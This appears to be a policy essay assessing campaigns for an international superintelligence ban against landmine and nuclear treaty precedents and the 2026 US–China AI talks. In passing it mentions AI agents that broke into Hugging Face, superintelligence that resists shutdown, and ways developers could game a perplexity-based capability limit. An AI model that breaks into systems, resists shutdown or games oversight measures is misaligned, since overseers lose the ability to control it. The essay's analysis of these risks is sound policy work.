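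That policy has since weakened. In 2022 the Biden administration agreed to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2022), but it sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. A memo from the Department of War (2025) ended the geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise the use of mines. The memo keeps the ban on mines that stay dangerous indefinitely, the kind that gave the campaign its best argument, and requires new mines to destroy themselves within 30 days.

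Russia has shown no such restraint in Ukraine, where it has laid mines extensively since invading in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland responded by leaving the treaty, and the last withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended its membership for the duration of the war, a step Landmine Monitor calls unlawful. The treaty still has 162 members, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a charity that clears mines. MAG also reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, or about 19 a day. The campaign's researchers recorded about 25 a day in 1999 and nine in 2013, so more than half of that improvement is gone. Much of the recent harm comes from wars in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, and from improvised mines that no government controls.

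The five countries that left are democracies with no history of contempt for humanitarian law. They had kept to the treaty for years and left when a neighbour outside it used the weapon in a major war. They left legally, since the treaty lets a member that is not at war withdraw with six months' notice.

### The model nuclear weapons convention

The model nuclear weapons convention of 1997 is a close precedent for MIRI's draft on superintelligence. Peter Weiss, an American lawyer who helped to write the convention, recounts its history in *Taking the Law Seriously* (Weiss, 2011). In a 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that governments had a duty to conclude negotiations on disarmament. Lawyers, doctors and scientists then spent several months drafting a treaty that such negotiations might produce, with some of them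 acting as sceptics. They wanted to show that a treaty was feasible, and did not expect governments to adopt their text as it stood.

The revised version of 2007 would abolish nuclear weapons in five phases.

| Time after the convention takes effect | What nuclear-armed states would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Take all weapons off alert and disable them |
| 2 years | Remove them from their deployment sites |
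| 5 years | Russia and the United States keep at most 1,000 each; China, France and Britain keep 100 each |
| 10 years | Russia and the United States keep 50 each; the other three keep 10 each |
| 15 years | Destroy the rest |

A new agency would run inspections, and private citizens who reported violations would have legal protection. No state could withdraw. The convention would take effect only after every nuclear-armed state had ratified it, along with at least 40 others that had reactors or nuclear programmes. This condition protected each nuclear power from disarming alone, but it also allowed any one of them to prevent the convention from taking effect.

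The project succeeded in getting a text into the UN. Costa Rica had it circulated to all members in 1997, and submitted the update with Malaysia in 2007. Ban Ki-moon, then secretary-general, called it "a good point of departure" in 2008. In December 2009, 124 governments, including China, India and Pakistan, voted for a General Assembly resolution that called for immediate negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention.

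No such negotiations followed. The three nuclear-armed states risked little by voting for them, since they knew the others would refuse. Treaty advocates have reason to remember this when China expresses support for a global framework for AI. The model convention countered the objection that nobody could write a workable disarmament treaty, but the nuclear powers had other reasons for keeping their weapons.

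### The nuclear prohibition treaty

Some of the same activists founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007, modelling it on the landmine campaign. Over the next few years, they and a group of sympathetic governments came to favour a simpler plan, a ban that other countries could conclude without the nuclear powers. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Austria then circulated a pledge to "fill the legal gap", which 127 governments eventually joined.

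In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations. Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva chaired the talks, which took about four weeks in 2017, and 122 countries voted for the resulting treaty. This was ten years after ICAN was founded and twenty years after the first model convention.

The treaty is much shorter than the model and leaves out most of its procedures. It forbids members to make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and took effect in 2021 after 50 ratifications. Its text, as given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), merely requires members to designate an authority to "negotiate and verify" the elimination of weapons programmes. The countries that wrote it had no nuclear weapons, so they did not need to settle details such as how many warheads Russia could keep in year five. If a General Assembly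 majority wrote a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China, it would probably leave out most of MIRI's provisions on chips for the same reason.

Before the negotiations, ICAN also asked members of parliament to sign an appeal for a ban treaty. After 2017 it replaced the appeal with a pledge to work for their own country to sign and ratify the treaty. This pledge is more exact than the one in ControlAI's British statement, because voters can check whether their country has joined. Since it came after the treaty had been negotiated, it could help recruit members but played no part in getting governments to write the treaty.

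Lawmakers in countries allied with the United States have had limited success. In the Netherlands, campaigners collected more than 45,000 signatures for a national ban on nuclear weapons, and parliament pressed the government to take part in the 2017 talks on a treaty banning them. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. In Australia, Anthony Albanese persuaded the Labor Party in 2018 to promise to sign and ratify the treaty if it won power. He became prime minister in 2022, and that autumn Australia abstained on the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, having voted against it in earlier years. By late 2025 Australia had not signed the treaty. It relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and the American embassy had warned that the treaty could obstruct cooperation with the United States.

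ControlAI's supporters in Britain could face the same difficulty. A prime minister can personally favour a treaty and still decide not to pursue it because an argument with Washington would do too much harm.

By September 2025, 74 countries had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and another 25 had signed but not ratified it, together about half the UN's members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or joined, nor has any NATO member. The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. The mechanism does not require the nuclear powers' consent.

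There is little sign that the treaty has changed what those powers do. No nuclear-armed state has cut its arsenal because of it, and several are expanding or modernising theirs. The news agency IPS reported that members of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, who include five of the nuclear-armed states, seldom acknowledged the prohibition treaty at their own review conference in 2026. The last draft of the final document still mentioned it, but the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* records that negotiators had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

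The evidence on finance is a little better. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, and cited the new UN treaty among its reasons. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX, which regularly count the industry's investors, found 306 banks, funds and insurers in 2022 and 260 in a report of early 2025. Those 260 still had hundreds of billions of dollars invested. The companies' most important customers are governments with growing arms budgets, so losing some investors is unlikely to stop a missile programme. Private money might matter more in AI, where companies need to raise enormous sums before they have earned them, though investors attracted by the prospect of superintelligence would be hard to deter.

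### The nuclear freeze

The American freeze movement also began with a short text. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It did not ask either country to give up the weapons it already had. The demand was easy to understand, and Forsberg argued that each side could verify most of the freeze with its own satellites and instruments.

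The nuclear freeze campaign spread quickly. In June 1982 perhaps a million people gathered in New York to call for a freeze and an end to the arms race. That year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after its supporters accepted amendments that weakened it, and the Senate rejected it that October. President Reagan opposed a freeze throughout, arguing that it would preserve a Soviet advantage. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states.

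The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, but in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Under it, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Historians have argued ever since about how much the protesters influenced the treaty.

Lawrence Wittner, in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), gives the protesters much of the credit for the change in Reagan's nuclear policy. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told him that the White House had seen the freeze campaign as a threat to funding for new weapons and to the president's re-election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), also found that public pressure pushed the administration towards arms talks. Paul Lettow argues instead, in *Ronald Reagan and His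 Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before the protests and built up American forces partly to get the Soviets to negotiate. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change in policy to January 1984 and stresses Reagan's fear of an accidental war after a tense NATO exercise two months earlier.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traces how Western and Soviet scientists who knew one another influenced Gorbachev's decisions, including his halt to nuclear tests in 1985. Gorbachev's role makes it harder to give American voters most of the credit. The freeze movement was strongest in 1982 and 1983, when there was no prospect of a treaty, and had lost much of its strength by the time Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on one.

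The origin of the INF Treaty suggests how both accounts could be partly right. In November 1981, while huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against new American missiles, Reagan proposed that neither side have any missiles of this type. Several of his officials liked the offer because they expected the Soviets to refuse it, and the Soviets did. Gorbachev later accepted it, and by then Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. The protests had given Reagan a reason to take a public position, and a new Soviet leader turned that position into a treaty. Nobody could have planned this sequence, but it gives campaigners a reason to collect promises from politicians even when they doubt the promises are sincere.

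### What carries over to superintelligence

If the countries that lay half the world's mines give them up under a landmine ban, roughly half the injuries stop, whatever other countries do. The nuclear prohibition treaty can also do some good without the nuclear powers, for example by helping people whose land those powers contaminated. But a ban on superintelligence has to stop every developer. If 190 countries kept to it and one developer still built a superintelligence and lost control of it, people in those countries would be no safer than if their governments had never signed.

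The economist Scott Barrett, who studies international agreements, calls this a "weakest link" problem in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). His main example is the eradication of smallpox, which would have failed if the virus had kept circulating in even one country. The campaign succeeded, with American and Soviet support. But every country wanted to be rid of smallpox, and poor countries mainly needed help, whereas some governments want to be the first to have superintelligence.

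A partial halt could still be worth something. With fewer companies in the race, those left might feel less pressure to cut corners, and researchers would have more time to work on alignment. But the delay could be short, perhaps only the six months that MIRI estimated if the United States stopped alone. The ban could even leave the work to the most reckless developers if only the more careful ones obeyed it.

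The European withdrawals from the Ottawa landmine treaty are a warning for an AI treaty. Poland and its neighbours left because a country outside the treaty was using a weapon that might give it an edge in one kind of ground fighting. A government that believed an outsider was close to superintelligence would have far more to fear, and the outcome might be decided in much less than the six months' notice that the Ottawa treaty requires. MIRI's draft tries to deal with this by making a country surrender its large chip clusters before it leaves. The Ottawa treaty has no similar rule, and one probably wouldn't have been possible, since any reasonably equipped workshop can make a mine for a few dollars.

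Advocates of an AI treaty have an advantage over the landmine campaign in this respect, because only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can build frontier AI today. A treaty is more likely to hold when fewer states have to keep it. If each state able to build superintelligence had a 95% chance of keeping its word for ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so is about 90% with two such states, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. The 95% is invented, but the decline explains why advocates are in a hurry. As training becomes more efficient, a treaty that needs the consent of two governments now might need that of ten later.

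Because there are few developers, middle powers are also less useful as a substitute for the great powers. Canada was able to lead a landmine treaty because it and its partners had mines to destroy, but it has no superintelligence programme of comparable scale to give up. It could still host negotiations, write a text and offer to inspect its own data centres, and countries in the chip supply chain could do more. The Montreal Protocol, one of PauseAI's precedents, restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. MIRI's draft would similarly restrict those countries' access to chips.

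The stigma that campaigners attached to landmines would be harder to attach to superintelligence. They could introduce ministers to people who had lost legs, and in 1996 the Red Cross published a study in which military officers doubted that mines were much use. Superintelligence has no victims yet, and the people trying to build it promise cures for diseases. The nuclear freeze movement is a more encouraging precedent because millions of people supported it out of fear of a war that had not happened, though they had photographs of Hiroshima and had grown up with nuclear weapons.

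Neither the model convention nor the prohibition treaty has disarmed any country. The model convention required every nuclear power to join, and 29 years later it has no members. ICAN and its allies dropped that condition and got a treaty, but it binds no nuclear-armed state. MIRI chose the stricter design, which requires both the United States and China to join from the start. That is the right choice for superintelligence, but it means that advocates, like the freeze campaigners, must persuade at least one of two rival governments to want a deal and then hope the other is willing.

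## Whether these routes can move Washington and Beijing

An obvious criticism of the treaty campaign is that it mostly lobbies people who cannot deliver a treaty. A halt to superintelligence needs both the United States and China, and neither can be committed by the British Parliament, the UN General Assembly or a group of progressive Democrats in Congress. Campaigners also have little money and few staff, so on this view they should use both for something more likely to change what the two governments and their companies do.

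Each part of the argument is open to question. Countries other than the United States and China might be able to delay AI development by themselves. An institution can sometimes influence a government it has no authority over. The campaigners are wasting their time only if somebody can name a better use for it.

### Whether other countries could slow development

ControlAI hopes to start with whichever countries it can convince. Andrea Miotti describes a "critical mass" of governments that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. They would enforce a ban through sanctions, inspections and joint monitoring, as governments have done to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

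But the countries that used those tools were mainly great powers, and their targets were weaker countries. The United States led the sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Britain, Canada and Germany would be using such tools against the United States, which guarantees their defence and could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding technology.

The supply chain offers a better chance, because chipmakers depend on foreign firms besides the Dutch company ASML. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's best machines. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If these countries cut off supplies together, production of leading AI chips would fall sharply once factories used up their stocks.

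The United States could retaliate here too, since ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. An embargo would also fall short of a halt, because existing chips would keep running. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run the treaty would allow, in under twelve days. The embargo would slow the growth of computing power, perhaps for years, which might help people working on alignment a great deal.

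ControlAI plans to expand to the rest of the G7. This would add Japan but leave out the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, so the group is not concentrating on the countries with the most control over AI chips. If the coalition is meant to have any power over the industry, an office in The Hague or Seoul would be more useful than one in Rome.

Britain has much less to bargain with. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), the country hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through software they control from abroad, and they could make the servers unusable.

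The 4% figure is more relevant to a ban, because a government can cut the power to a building without the cloud companies' software. But if world capacity doubled every year, losing all of Britain's share would delay its growth by only about three weeks.

The same researchers want middle powers to work together for nearly the opposite purpose. They propose that Britain join Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in developing the next generation of advanced AI, through a consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. They argue that access to American models can end suddenly, as it did when US export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend its newest ones. A minister who worries about dependence on the United States may find this more attractive than a ban. The two plans are compatible if the consortium stops short of superintelligence, but a country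 that has spent billions on catching up will probably be less willing to stop.

A coalition of middle powers could be more useful after an agreement between the United States and China than before one. Countries that had already passed bans and trained inspectors could prolong a halt that those two had begun without them.

### Whether any country gains from uncontrollable AI

Des Browne thinks self-interest could hold a coalition together. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, so the country that built one would be handing power to the machine. He concludes that no government has an interest in anyone building one. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first, then gather other states behind a global ban.

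The argument works if governments are sure that nobody could control a superintelligence. Most are not sure, and a simple model shows how much depends on their estimate of the risk. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points and losing it to a rival at −50, while a loss of control means −1,000 for everyone. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do. The table gives the average result for one of the two governments.

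| | 5% risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival stops | +45 | −120 |
| It stops and its rival races | −98 | −240 |
| Both race | −26 | −180 |

These points are invented, but they show how the incentives change with the level of risk. At both 5% and 20%, as Browne says, the two governments do better if they both stop than if they both race. At 5%, each would do even better by cheating, so a treaty would need penalties harsh enough to remove the temptation. At 20%, each would willingly stop if it knew the other had. With these points, cheating stops being the better choice at a risk of about 9%.

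In the model, a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, even at a 20% risk of catastrophe. Fear alone therefore does not produce a halt, and the two governments would also need a way to check on each other. A more frightened government does have less reason to cheat, which supports ControlAI's belief that officials have to understand the danger, but the officials who matter most here are in Washington and Beijing.

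American officials do not talk as though they accept Browne's premise. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He worried about what China would do with AI, and did not seem to think an American model might be just as dangerous to Americans.

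### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026, and they expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Accounts conflict over what was agreed at the first meeting, in Beijing in May. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported an agreement to establish shared guardrails. Trump told reporters only that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and briefs.co's *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026) noted that neither side had announced a working group. Trump's more modest account fits what followed, since the governments took another four months to set up a formal dialogue.

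Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

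At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh of the eight outcomes.

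The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general, so a reader of White House statements could now take a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban AI, and campaigners will have to define the word every time they use it.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that the two governments had not said which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, or how much they would tell each other. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why these details matter. If OpenAI's agents had got into a Chinese hospital instead, Beijing could have mistaken an accident for an attack, and a quick call might have prevented a crisis. But OpenAI took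 nearly two weeks to notice the break-in, and with a similar delay the American government would have had no warning to pass on.

Bessent gave more details of the talks in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow development. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

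Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump later told NBC that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced the most specific result, which was that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not be able to start a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

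In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) thought the September summit might go down as a "fatal blunder", at which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also saw no major breakthrough, but valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. For treaty advocates, the main gain is that American and Chinese officials now have an official reason to meet and discuss how to test dangerous models. Verifying any later agreement would require much the same discussions.

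The American position is more consistent than it looks. Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that Washington accepts voluntary coordination but refuses anything binding. The agreements with Xi fit this pattern, since they require talks but leave both countries free to build what they like.

China's interest in limits might give treaty advocates a better opening. Its government called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), and Xi raised human control at both autumn meetings. But "human control" can mean that the Communist Party decides what an AI system may do, and a government can want that without wanting less capable systems.

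A country that is behind also has an ordinary strategic reason to want limits. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. An American official who agrees may suspect that Beijing wants a treaty so it can catch up. But if China is that far behind, the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead while it tested whether Beijing was serious. The claim that any pause would let China win only makes sense if the American lead is small.

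### Whether campaigners influenced the talks

Some of what the governments agreed resembles things that treaty advocates and their allies had already requested.

| What the two governments agreed or planned | The nearest earlier proposal |
|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | The hotline in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty |
| An exchange of methods for testing models | Sanders's request in May that scientists share technical information |
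| Human involvement in major military decisions | The red lines campaign's examples on nuclear launches and autonomous weapons |
| No counterpart | A limit on training compute, a ban on some AI research, or a prohibition of superintelligence |

The similarities prove little, because the governments adopted nothing that only a treaty advocate would have proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, so anyone who wanted to prevent a misunderstanding over AI would think of one. The military agreement extends one that Joe Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024.

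The timing also does little to show whether advocates influenced the two governments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. It also followed the break-in at Hugging Face and several other incidents. Sanders's Senate office published his request for a treaty days before the May summit, but by then the governments already planned to discuss AI.

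Bessent, the official most closely associated with the channel, justifies it by the need to avoid misunderstandings between the two countries, a traditional concern of diplomats. The campaigns may have made it easier for him to raise the subject with a president who dislikes regulation, but no public evidence shows that they did. Any influence they had probably came through the scientists and company heads who repeated the warning, who had their own reasons to speak.

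### Other uses of the same effort

Campaigners could lobby the American executive branch directly, since it can act much faster than Congress. The export controls that cut off Anthropic's newest models required no vote in Congress. Presidents also negotiate treaties, so persuading one cabinet secretary could help more than persuading fifty backbench MPs.

Small organisations struggle to get access to an administration that wants the AI companies to win, because those companies have far more to offer it. They might still get a hearing if they helped officials with a problem they already had. For example, the Treasury needs a list of incidents that would trigger a call to Beijing, and writing one doesn't require believing that AI could cause human extinction. But this work depends heavily on individuals, and a new secretary can drop it. Support in Congress or from the public makes it more likely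 to survive.

Beijing is even harder to move than Washington, because foreign campaigners cannot go from office to office in the National People's Congress, China's legislature, collecting signatures. Scientists have the best access. Since 2023, a series of inexpensive meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety has brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chinese participants cannot speak for their government, but some advise it, a connection that none of the treaty campaigns has.

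Verification research may be the best investment. Secure monitoring built into chips is still years away, and political will can't shorten the wait much once a crisis has begun. In the model above, a government that fears losing control still races if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped. Good verification would also help with a weaker agreement, such as a limit on training runs or a promise to report them.

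Narrower regulation is more likely to become law than a ban. A rule requiring companies to record large training runs, report incidents within days and admit outside testers would apply to today's industry and create records and inspectors that a treaty could use later. But governments might pass it and consider the matter closed. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years could also reasonably think that working on incident reports is a poor use of that time.

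The alternatives are good, but campaigners would not advance them much by giving up on legislators. ControlAI's few parliamentary staff could not design a secure chip, and Chinese scientists would have no particular reason to confide in them. Money is easier to redirect than staff, so the criticism applies better to the next donation than to the work already done. A donor should probably fund a group that tests ways of monitoring data centres rather than a new briefing team in another G7 country.

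### Limits agreed among the companies

The companies could also agree on limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers set a series of limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards, and the limits would change as safeguards improved. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

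OpenAI's plan goes well beyond what Altman had asked of the Security Council two months earlier, but it is not a prohibition. A prohibition would bar developers from building superintelligence until there was reason to lift the ban, whereas the plan lets them proceed in stages for as long as they can satisfy whoever judges the safeguards. The choice of judge would matter more than the limits. If the companies judged their own safeguards, a firm that had spent billions on a model would be deciding whether it could use that model.

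Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki had. Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that developers could easily game the measure and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer could evade the limit by training a model up to it, then using all its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. It could also make the model assign probability more evenly across possible next words. This would worsen the score without changing which word is most likely, so the model would keep most of its ability. Inspectors would need several measures, including tests of what the finished system can do.

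An agreement among companies has a large advantage over everything the treaty campaigns have produced, because the people making it control the training runs. Five or six firms could start next month, but any of them could quit just as quickly, and a company that was falling behind would be the most tempted. Chinese developers would have to join, or the American ones would fear losing the race, as governments do. American competition law could also be an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, so the companies would probably want the government's permission.

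Governments could fix several of these weaknesses by making the limits compulsory and appointing the judge. The proposal therefore unexpectedly helps the campaigners. Officials have often treated limits on capability as something only outsiders want, but two leading companies are now discussing how to measure them. Officials can ask why a limit good enough for a voluntary agreement should not be law. Pachocki had signed the red lines call a year earlier, though that is weak evidence that the campaign gave OpenAI the idea.

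### Waiting for a crisis

Many advocates accept that governments will not sign a treaty under present conditions. They expect a crisis to change this, and want the treaty text, supporters and technical methods to be ready when it comes. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic version of this argument in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, writing that only a real or perceived crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas lying around.

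The limited nuclear test ban of 1963 is a good example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued about a ban for years before the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. The following summer they were able to finish the treaty in less than two weeks because they had earlier work to draw on, including an American and British draft. They left underground tests legal, largely because they could not agree on inspections.

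The Hugging Face break-in was a smaller test of the same idea. ControlAI had been working on legislation for months, so Alex Sobel could introduce a full bill in September, while the incident was still in the news. Without that work, he might only have been able to give a speech. The break-in increased demand for action, but it didn't make a ban the obvious choice. Washington and Beijing took up a communication channel and talks on testing, the ideas that required the least of them.

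A worse incident could have a different effect, though not necessarily the one advocates want. If a rogue system shut down a country's hospitals, the government might halt development. Or it might decide that AI was too dangerous to leave to companies, take over the leading laboratory and race to build a system that could defend the country. Which response seemed natural to officials would depend partly on what they had heard beforehand, which is a reason to brief them early.

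The first unmistakable sign that a superintelligence had escaped control might come too late for any treaty. The plan therefore depends on a disaster serious enough to change policy but small enough to survive, and nobody can count on one happening.

Some kinds of preparation also stay useful longer than others. A method for detecting secret training runs remains useful until the hardware changes. A draft treaty may save a few months, provided somebody updates the numbers. Political support fades fastest. Browne wrote his article for RUSI as he retired from the House of Lords, and every election removes some of the lawmakers ControlAI has briefed. An organisation that relies on the crisis argument has to keep repeating its briefings, perhaps for a decade, without being able to show that they will soon produce results.

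### Whether asking for a ban does harm

People who want moderate rules sometimes worry that campaigners for a ban will make the whole subject sound absurd. Others expect compulsory testing to look like common sense next to a proposal for life imprisonment.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones, using online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements with 2,772 people. The presence of a radical group increased support for a moderate one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical aims. ControlAI and MIRI have radical aims but conventional tactics, so the study gives little reason to expect them to help or harm more moderate groups. The participants were also reacting to imaginary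 protest groups, and a minister choosing between two bills may react differently.

British politics in 2026 shows no obvious damage. The business committee recommended a legal duty on developers two months after Sobel introduced his ban, and Burnham made AI a priority for the G20. In the United States the risk comes more from poor drafting. Opponents can use the broad definition in the Sanders bill against the next bill, even if the next bill has a narrower one.

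A national ban may also just move the work elsewhere. This objection is strong for Britain, because the government would lose what influence it has over Google DeepMind if the company moved its work to California. Supporters can answer that a country has to ban something itself before it can credibly ask others to. That is true, but a country that was giving up more would set a more persuasive example.

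An American ban would be harder to escape. Companies would need somewhere else with enough electricity, staff and chips, and the United States already controls where its best chips go. The November restrictions also covered chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, and officials could use similar rules against an American company that tried to continue its research in the Gulf. But American officials could not stop a Chinese developer from using chips it already had or chips made in China.

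Parliament could avoid most of this problem by amending Sobel's bill so that the British ban takes effect only after the United States or a specified group of other countries has passed a similar law. The duty to seek an international agreement could still take effect at once.
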